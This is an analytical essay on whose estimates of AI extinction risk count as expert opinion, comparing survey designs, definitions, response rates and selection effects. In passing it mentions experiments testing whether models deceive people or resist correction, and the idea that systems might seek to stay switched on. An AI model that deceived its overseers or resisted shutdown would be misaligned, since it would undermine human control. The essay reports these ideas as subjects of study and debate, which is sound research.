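# Whose opinion counts as expert opinion on AI extinction risk

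## The groups called experts, and what each was asked

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outdoes people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers fear that humans could lose control of such systems and that everyone could die as a result. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Instead, the organisers of a handful of surveys have asked people with some claim to expertise to estimate the probability. Journalists, campaigners and politicians then report the results as what "experts" think.

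The answers range from under 1% to 25% or more, depending on whom the organisers asked. Superforecasters are at the low end. They earned the label by forecasting unusually well in earlier scored tournaments, regardless of their subject knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute included both superforecasters and subject experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For extinction from AI by 2100, Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives a median of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

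Machine learning researchers, who publish work on systems that learn from data, gave higher estimates. The research group AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in December 2024, and the median answer was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders who attended a summit for the field had a median of 25%. The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives two numbers for its experts, one for each of two possible futures.

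| Group | Date | Outcome | Time limit | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, from AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | June–October 2022 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
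| AI experts (XPT) | June–October 2022 | Extinction, from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Experts (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe, from AI | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only the two XPT groups answered the same question, so only their figures in the last column can be compared to see which group is more worried.

### Three different events

XPT defined extinction by AI as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. ESPAI used a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This would include a world where eight billion people survive but permanently lose all say over their future, which XPT's definition excludes. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years.

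Catastrophe and disempowerment overlap, but neither includes all of the other. A plague that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not disempowerment, while a bloodless and permanent takeover would be disempowerment but not a catastrophe. So there is no way to convert between the ESPAI and LEAP rows.

In XPT, the same people forecast both extinction and catastrophe from AI, which gives a fairly clean measure of how much the choice of event matters. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, between five and six times their figure for extinction. The AI experts' median was 12%, four times their 3% for extinction. A reporter could therefore accurately quote the AI experts at either 3% or 12%, provided the event is stated too.

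The safety leaders were asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no mention of AI. Given who these people are, AI presumably accounts for most of the 25%, but the figure also includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%, thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such a future might not be bad. Reporting the 25% as the leaders' estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone would therefore be inaccurate.

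Outside these surveys the word "catastrophe" gets looser still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a format in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 participants. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that scale within five years if business went on as usual. In LEAP, $100 billion in damage is enough only for a lesser category, the "major harm event", which 50 deaths would also satisfy. The median LEAP expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. (On this milder question, then, the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group.)

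### Deadlines and conditions

The XPT superforecasters gave higher probabilities of extinction from AI for longer periods, with medians of 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. ESPAI's main question has no deadline. AI Impacts gives some respondents a version with a hundred-year limit, and its *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that in 2023 the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. People reasoning carefully about time would probably give a lower number for one century than for all of the future, so the similar medians suggest that many respondents were offering a rough sense of the danger more than a calculation.

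LEAP's 2% and 10% each assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030, and neither is the median expert's overall estimate. A person's overall probability is the average of their conditional ones, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. Two people can therefore agree on the risk under each condition and still report different overall risks. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that both people answer 2% for slow and 10% for rapid. If one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, their overall figure is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the other thinks it has a 50% chance, theirs is 6%.

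A good deal of the disagreement between the XPT groups seems to be about whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and less of it about what happens afterwards. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, roughly AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% without that assumption, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. With it, the medians were 6% and 1% for extinction by 2100, and 7% and 3% for extinction by 2200, a little over twofold. The comparison is rough, since only 20-odd AI experts took part and the later question did not restrict the cause of extinction to AI.

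An unconditional forecast includes the chance that someone, such as a government, prevents the disaster. Hadshar lists successful regulation among the reasons for low numbers in the XPT. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict laws, her forecast is not evidence that such laws are unnecessary.

### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. A few very high answers can raise the mean far above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites both for a 2023 ESPAI question that 1,321 researchers answered. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Similarly, if five people answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5%, but the mean would be 16.4% because the highest answer makes up about four-fifths of the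 total.

Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much the reader trusts the high answers. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the respondent who said 65% is correct matters a lot. Someone who suspects that the high answers are careless, or a kind of protest, will prefer the median, which those answers barely affect. A difference between one group's mean and another group's median doesn't show that the groups disagree.

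Both summaries also leave out the spread of answers. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for ESPAI's December 2024 round as 1%, 10% and 25%. Machine learning researchers differ among themselves about as much as the fields differ from each other. A quarter of them answered 1% or less, not so far from the superforecasters, and another quarter answered at or above the safety leaders' median.

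### Three things "expert" can mean

Even if every group had answered the same question in the same form, their numbers would still differ, and a reader would still have to decide whose to use. The word "expert" doesn't help much with that decision, because people use it for at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

The groups called experts have three kinds of expertise. Machine learning researchers can build the technology, as can insiders, the current and former leaders and employees of the companies that make the most capable models. Alignment specialists, who try to keep advanced AI under human control or in line with human aims, study how a trained system might come to pursue aims its makers did not intend, and what could stop it. People who are good at building AI may have given this hazard little attention. When AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how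 much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Superforecasters are skilled at turning patchy evidence into probabilities that prove about right, though they have shown this mostly on political and economic questions that resolved soon.

Each of these groups has relevant expertise, but estimating the probability of extinction requires judging several questions together, and no profession trains people in all of them. In their written arguments, XPT teams disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would be misaligned, whether it would have any means of killing everyone (teams mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains), and whether people would hand it control of critical systems. Machine learning researchers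 know something about the arrival date, alignment specialists about misalignment, and biologists about pathogens. Whether institutions would give up control is a question for social scientists, if any profession can answer it.

### What a layperson can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considers the general form of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He describes a layperson who can't judge the subject directly and faces experts who disagree, and he lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might still use.

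Goldman's list starts with the arguments themselves. A layperson may be unable to check the premises but can sometimes see that one side keeps answering objections while the other repeats itself. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence, and it is fallible because a quick debater can be wrong.

Then there is agreement among other experts, which is where survey figures come in. Goldman's warning is that heads are not worth counting unless the people have made up their own minds to some degree. Say that expert X asserts a claim H, and that Y agrees with X. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

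P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

A disciple who repeats whatever X says would agree whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities equal 1, so even a thousand such disciples would add no evidence. ESPAI's larger sample, over 1,500 respondents against 59 in the safety leaders' survey, therefore does not settle which survey to believe. It also matters how independently the members of each group reached their views. Independence is also in doubt for superforecasters, whom Hadshar describes as a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

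Outside appraisal means the judgement of people able to assess the experts, including the judgement behind degrees and prizes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their contributions to machine learning, but no jury has ever assessed anybody's estimates of extinction risk.

The fourth kind is interests and biases, and every group has some. Company staff earn their living from AI, and alignment specialists work in a field that exists because people think AI is dangerous. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in an interview about the risks, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her. Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to handle than one person's, because the field's agreement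 is then weaker evidence than it seems.

That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who can't follow the astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Track record is hard to use for extinction, because humanity's survival to date fits a forecast of 0.38% by 2100 and a forecast of 25% almost equally well, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if extinction happened.

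### Where selection acts

Before a layperson can apply any of these tests, other people's choices have determined which experts the layperson sees. A selection effect is a difference in a group's average opinion that comes from how people got into the group or the sample, and it can arise at five points.

People who find the case for AI danger convincing have more reason to go into safety work than people who find it silly, so safety specialists would be more worried than average even if the work taught them nothing. Kestin and Soares suggest that career selection could have the opposite effect on machine learning researchers, lowering their estimates of the risk, though they allow that understanding the technical difficulties could raise those estimates.

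People's views on the risks also affect who stays at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would quit if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. When someone leaves out of worry, the average level of worry among the remaining staff drops a little, even though none of them has changed their mind.

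Next, an organiser decides whom to invite. For the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. Portfolio notes that this probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less there.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate causes non-response bias if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In the 2023 round, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher risk estimates, so the resulting biases need not all run in the same direction.

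A survey at a Harvard lecture illustrates how much self-selection can matter. In March 2026, before Soares spoke there about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 audience members answered a version of the ESPAI question. Their median was 50%, ten times the researchers' figure in 2023. Some of that gap must come from the wording, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, because they had told the audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But the people who chose to attend a lecture with that title were also not a random sample.

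The last group is people whom someone chose to quote. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of AI companies and has so far released 12. According to SMARTmania, Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

People who give a number are also more likely to be quoted. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, who put the risk at 60–80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group said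 that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, so their answers can't be included in a median or mean.

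## Researchers who publish in machine learning

Organisers who choose whom to invite can let their own view of the risk influence the choice, sometimes without noticing. AI Impacts leaves less room for this by emailing everyone who has recently published at certain leading AI venues and whose address it can find. Reviewers at those venues accept or reject papers on topics such as image recognition and language models without considering an author's opinion about extinction.

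The main attraction of machine learning researchers as an expert population, meaning the people whose views a report presents as "what experts think", is that a critic who dislikes the results can't easily claim that somebody picked the members for their opinions. The group is also large enough for an analyst to split up, although a large group can still be wrong, as Goldman's disciples show. AI Impacts can compare researchers who studied in Asia with the rest, or people who have thought about the subject for years with people who never have, and see whether the worry is concentrated in one part of the field. Such comparisons would hardly be possible with 59 safety leaders.

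*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, identifies respondents' first-hand knowledge of the field's progress and obstacles as the strength of surveys of machine learning researchers. The review also warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be over-represented. That optimism could push estimates of extinction risk either way. For example, people who expect AI to stall have little reason to fear it or to make a career of it, so the surveys may miss some people who would give low estimates.

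Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, makes a more modest case for asking these people. She says commentators have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public could take comfort from it. A survey can refute the assumption even if every number in it is a rough guess, and Grace thinks the numbers are rough. She recommends treating them as a reason for more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

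### How the survey works

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added ICLR, a conference of similar standing, along with AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That brought the list to around 20,000 people.

Everyone on the list gets an announcement, then an individual email invitation, then several reminders. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also pays each participant $50, according to Grace, for about 15 minutes of their time. The vague wording and the payment are both meant to give people with no particular interest in AI risk nearly as much reason to answer as people preoccupied with it.

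The questionnaire is too long for one person to answer, so each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. Because the selection is random, the people who answer a question should resemble the whole sample, apart from random error. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it. Some critics had seen the small number of answers to a question and wrongly concluded that most respondents skipped it.

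Every respondent gets two questions that touch on extinction. In one, they give the chance of each of five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent gets one of three versions of the other question, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or disempowerment. The second asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The third adds a hundred-year limit to the general version.

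The narrower versions give a check on the general one. Anything that happens within a century also happens at some time, so a group that puts the risk at 5% within a century ought to put it at 5% or more overall. (Researchers are not always this consistent from one wording to another.)

### Four rounds of answers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions have stayed almost identical from round to round. Readers can therefore follow the answers over time.

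| Round | Researchers in the results | Venues | Median for the worst outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 5% (extinction or disempowerment) | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% (extinction or disempowerment) | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) | 2042 |

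The first-round paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), has only the "extremely bad" question. The median respondent gave that outcome a 5% probability and an "extremely good" one 20%. Figures from 2022 onwards are for the general version of the extinction or disempowerment question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round as the largest survey of its kind. That round used a much bigger pool of authors, and the median was still 5%.

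AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The median doubled in a little over a year, but the change in opinion behind it may be small. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once slightly more than half the answers are 10% or above. That seems to be about what happened. With the three versions of the question pooled, 1,489 people answered in 2024, and 51% of them said 10% or more, according to Portfolio. If one respondent in fifty had said 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3% on the general version.

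### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought many of the questions approached AI from the standpoint of people who already fear extinction.

If he is right, the survey's questions might lead respondents towards higher numbers, or might put off sceptics who find the whole subject overblown, so that their views go uncounted.

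In reply to the charge that the questions are leading, Grace says the survey focuses less on extinction than critics suppose. Half of the 2023 respondents answered a question about everyday dangers, such as misinformation, inequality and help for authoritarian rulers, before seeing any mention of extinction. The question about extinction or disempowerment comes near the end. This answers the complaint about question order better than it answers Dietterich's objection. Simply asking for a probability of extinction suggests that the probability is worth estimating, and a respondent who disagrees can only enter zero or leave the box empty.

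Grace accepts that some people don't respond because of their opinions, and she knows of a few cases. A "tiny informal poll" suggested that they might make up about 10% of those who don't respond, though she doubts the share is that high. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could say why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI down.

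If the 10% figure is right, objectors would be about 9% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to in 2024, since about 90% didn't reply. Among those who did reply, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If every objector would have put it below 10%, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, the share of all the researchers contacted at 10% or more would be 0.91 × 51%, or about 46%. Grace is right that this is a small effect on the overall picture, but it would move the median below 10%, because only slightly more than half of the respondents were at 10% or above.

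### What a 10% response rate allows

Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. In a comment under it, a reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who took part.

Grace replies that 15% is normal for a survey like this one. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%. Rates fell as the invitation list grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. By that standard, the 2023 round did well and the 2024 round, at 10%, did about as expected.

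A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. If 10% of researchers answer and 51% of those put the risk at 10% or more, the answers alone show only that between about 5% and 95% of the whole field would do so. The lower figure assumes that everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, and the upper one assumes the reverse. Narrowing the range requires evidence or assumptions about how much more willing one side was to respond.

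Let *s* be the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and suppose that such people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share among all the researchers on the list is then

s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With *s* = 0.51 and *k* = 2, this gives 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.98), or about 34%. Since 2,052 of 19,874 people replied, we can also work out what response rate each side must have had.

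| How much likelier the worried were to respond | True share at 10% or more | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times | 34% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 times | 21% | 26% | 6% |
| 9.4 times | 10% | 53% | 6% |

A twofold difference in response rates, such as 15% against 8%, is easy to believe because people are more likely to answer surveys on subjects they care about. The difference in the last row is harder to believe. For only one researcher in ten to hold this view, more than half of the worried researchers would have had to reply to an email that didn't mention risk, compared with about one in eighteen of the others.

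The 51% is much better evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk than that half of them do, though journalists tend to conflate the two claims. The true share is below half if researchers who see that much risk were even 5% more likely to respond to the survey. No difference in willingness to respond that seems at all likely would make it less than a substantial minority.

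The comparison with 2023 is fragile in the same way. The response rate dropped from 15% to 10% in the same round that the median rose, so some of the rise could come from a change in who answered. AI also advanced a good deal between the two rounds, which would be a good reason for researchers to become more worried.

### Whether the worried answered more

Grace thinks safety researchers probably respond more often than others. They tend to know about the survey and like it, and a few have written to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But she disputes that this could account for the headline result.

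Part of her case is that most people can't tell from the invitation that the survey will ask about extinction. Around 15% of those who open it look at some questions and leave without answering any, but extinction appears only on the third page, and she suspects that most of them have gone by then. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the final page. She also calculates that even if the 5% who left early were the least worried of all, and those who skipped the extinction question were the next least worried, the median answer for 2023 would still have been 5%.

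Some people might recognise AI Impacts or Grace herself and guess the theme. In 2022 she varied the affiliations and logos on the invitation, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate. She admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email to get more replies.

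Grace's best evidence comes from the question about how much respondents had thought about smarter-than-human machines. The lowest answer was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". The next was "a little", for people who had been in a few conversations where the subject came up. Grace looked at only the 2023 respondents who chose one of these two answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

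These people couldn't remember thinking about the subject, so they are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire out of concern about AI risk or to promote a view of it. The result rules out the idea that safety enthusiasts produced the 5%, but it doesn't exclude every bias. Among people who have given the subject little thought, pessimists may still be more willing to answer than optimists.

Respondents' views on policy also suggest that the sample wasn't packed with people who wanted to sound the alarm. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked in 2024 what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Of those surveyed, 34% chose a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. If alarmed people had filled the sample,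 though, a third of respondents would presumably not have favored faster development.

The thought-level check, however, raises doubts about the group's claim to expertise. If researchers who have barely considered the matter give the same median as the whole sample, then considering it may have little effect on the answer. A defender can say that general knowledge of machine learning is enough to arrive at 5% without special study, while a sceptic can say that 5% is simply what educated people write when asked about a grave possibility they have never examined. Grace has some evidence against the sceptic. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest, whereas one might expect people to lower a careless estimate after more thought. But this evidence is inconclusive, since those respondents may have thought a lot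 about the subject because it already worried them.

### University College London asks for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed much the same profession at nearly the same time, with a very different headline result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they report that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

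The team, which included Jack Stilgoe, built its sample from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing). These had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June 2024. It sent two reminders and offered no payment.

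One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for a single answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk got 3.4%. (Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them.)

The worries were scattered, so 3.4% is less negligible than it sounds; the most common worry had only about three times that share. The categories also split up some of what ESPAI covers in one question. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are all separate categories, though the last covers loss of meaning through automation as well as loss of power. Since one answer can fall into several categories, these three and the 3.4% together account for between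 4% and 10% of the answers. "Malicious use" could include a few more such answers, because a person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus may well be thinking of mass death.

Even on the most generous count, about nine in ten researchers wrote something else. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to safety researchers' attention to long-term and speculative dangers, and as a sign that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They also object to ESPAI treating researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future.

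### How both results can be true

The 3% is a share of people and ESPAI's 10% is a probability, so the two numbers cannot directly contradict each other. A researcher might give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance at some point in the future and be nearly certain that AI-generated lies will distort the next election in her country. She would answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. If every researcher were like her, ESPAI's median would be 10% and UCL's share for existential risk would be zero.

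Conversely, someone might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it as their greatest worry, because of what is at stake. The UCL figure therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how probable researchers think extinction is.

When AI Impacts asked about concern in ESPAI, as the UCL team did, researchers also put misinformation well ahead of runaway AI. Its 2024 respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

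Still, it is odd for someone to see a 10% chance that human control will end and yet worry more about deepfakes. One explanation is that ESPAI's main question has no deadline, so the 10% may refer to a distant future. People also worry more about harms that they can already see or feel able to do something about. Or respondents may have given the 10% only because they had to enter a number, and it may not play much part in how they think about their work. The UCL answers are some evidence for this last explanation, though the others could also account for them.

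Researchers' beliefs about what AI can become also seem to affect what they worry about. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to complain of hype (10% compared with 2%).

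### The two samples compared

| | ESPAI | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| People on the list | 2023 authors at six leading venues | Authors of arXiv papers in four AI categories, 2020–2024 |
| Invitations | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Replied or began | 2,052 (10.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Analysed | 1,580 (8.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Grace has criticised the UCL survey for a 4% response rate, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The figures differ because the 7.6% includes everyone who began the questionnaire, while the 4% includes only those whose answers were analysed. Whichever count is used for both surveys, ESPAI had the higher response rate, but the gap is smaller than the one between its 15% in 2023 and UCL's 4%.

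Grace also complained that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, had not been open about how it chose its population, and had thrown out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper addresses the second complaint by explaining where the names came from. The third applies to ESPAI too, which dropped 23% of its own replies in 2024 because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The complaint about non-response bias stands. The UCL team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions probably differ from those who don't, but the paper doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents and includes nothing like Grace's thought-level check.

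The UCL population is also broader. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, whereas people who publish at NeurIPS or ICML usually work on the methods themselves. The narrower group seems the better choice for judging how AI might escape control, and the broader one for learning what worries people who work with AI. Like ESPAI, the UCL survey provides little information about the staff of the leading companies, since 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

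### Other surveys of the profession

Three further surveys help to fill in the picture, though none of them asked for a probability of extinction.

The AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly about whether the field was heading in the right direction. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, and 77% prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. A respondent who doubts that scaling will be enough could give a low probability of extinction simply because she expects the dangerous technology to arrive late.

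In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. The sample is small and a news site ran the poll, so the percentages deserve little weight by themselves, but the larger surveys have also found a mixture of hope and alarm.

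Luye Bao and two colleagues examined that mixture more carefully in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, whom they found through a database of journal articles. About 8% of the people they contacted responded, close to the UCL rate. The team grouped respondents by how they rated both AI's risks and its benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, rated both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public in a parallel survey. Only 20.6% of the scientists were plainly positive, and 9.5% were sceptical.

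## Specialists in AI alignment and safety

Few of the researchers who answer these surveys study how people might lose control of an AI system, and the case for asking alignment specialists instead starts there. Someone can spend a career improving image recognition without ever having to consider whether a very capable system would let its operators switch it off. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, points out that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert either. (He puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, so he is hardly neutral.)

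Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Yampolskiy's comparison and gives some figures that support it. He asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find certain subgoals useful, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. If the case for extinction depends on these ideas, many people in a general survey of the profession are estimating the risk without being familiar with the argument for it.

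Specialists also follow experiments that test whether models deceive people or resist correction. When newspapers report such behaviour, specialists are more likely than other researchers to know how much the experiment's set-up encouraged it.

A vocabulary test is a crude measure of understanding, though. In the same survey, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and presumably most of them do their jobs well.

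### The Summit on Existential Security

The 25% median and 34% mean for AI safety leaders come from attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for people working to reduce risks to humanity's survival. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who consented, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. None of them answered below 5%, whereas a quarter of the researchers in ESPAI's 2024 round said 1% or less.

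The organiser is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs events for people who want to do as much good as they can. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes how it filled the roughly 160 places at an earlier edition. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, partly for their work and partly for how helpful they might be to the others. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend lesser-known contacts. It said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work, and it wanted grantmakers and organisers to attend as well as researchers. If the 2026 edition had a similar mix, some of the 59 "leaders" fund or manage alignment work without doing any themselves.

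When the 2026 results came out, a critic objected that the attendees came mostly from one like-minded circle, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and that some had read influential memos from that circle before answering. The organisers accepted that they had selected for a certain outlook, but thought many attendees had formed their views well before the event. Another commenter listed schools of thought outside the circle. Some of their members, such as campaigners for a pause on AI, are more alarmed than the typical attendee, while academic machine learning researchers are less alarmed, so it is hard to tell whether a broader guest list would have raised or lowered the median.

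Respondents don't seem to have answered simply to attract more money to their own work. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research as one of the fields that most deserved significant extra resources, which placed it tenth of 14 options. Respondents also leaned slightly against giving more resources to the problem of misaligned AI taking over. However, advocacy and policy work, which some of them presumably do, ranked near the top.

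### Earlier surveys of the field

For at least a decade, people who theorise about advanced AI have rated its existential risk higher than people who build it have. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

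*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the best-documented early survey of safety researchers. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and got 44 replies. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, the first because humanity had done too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

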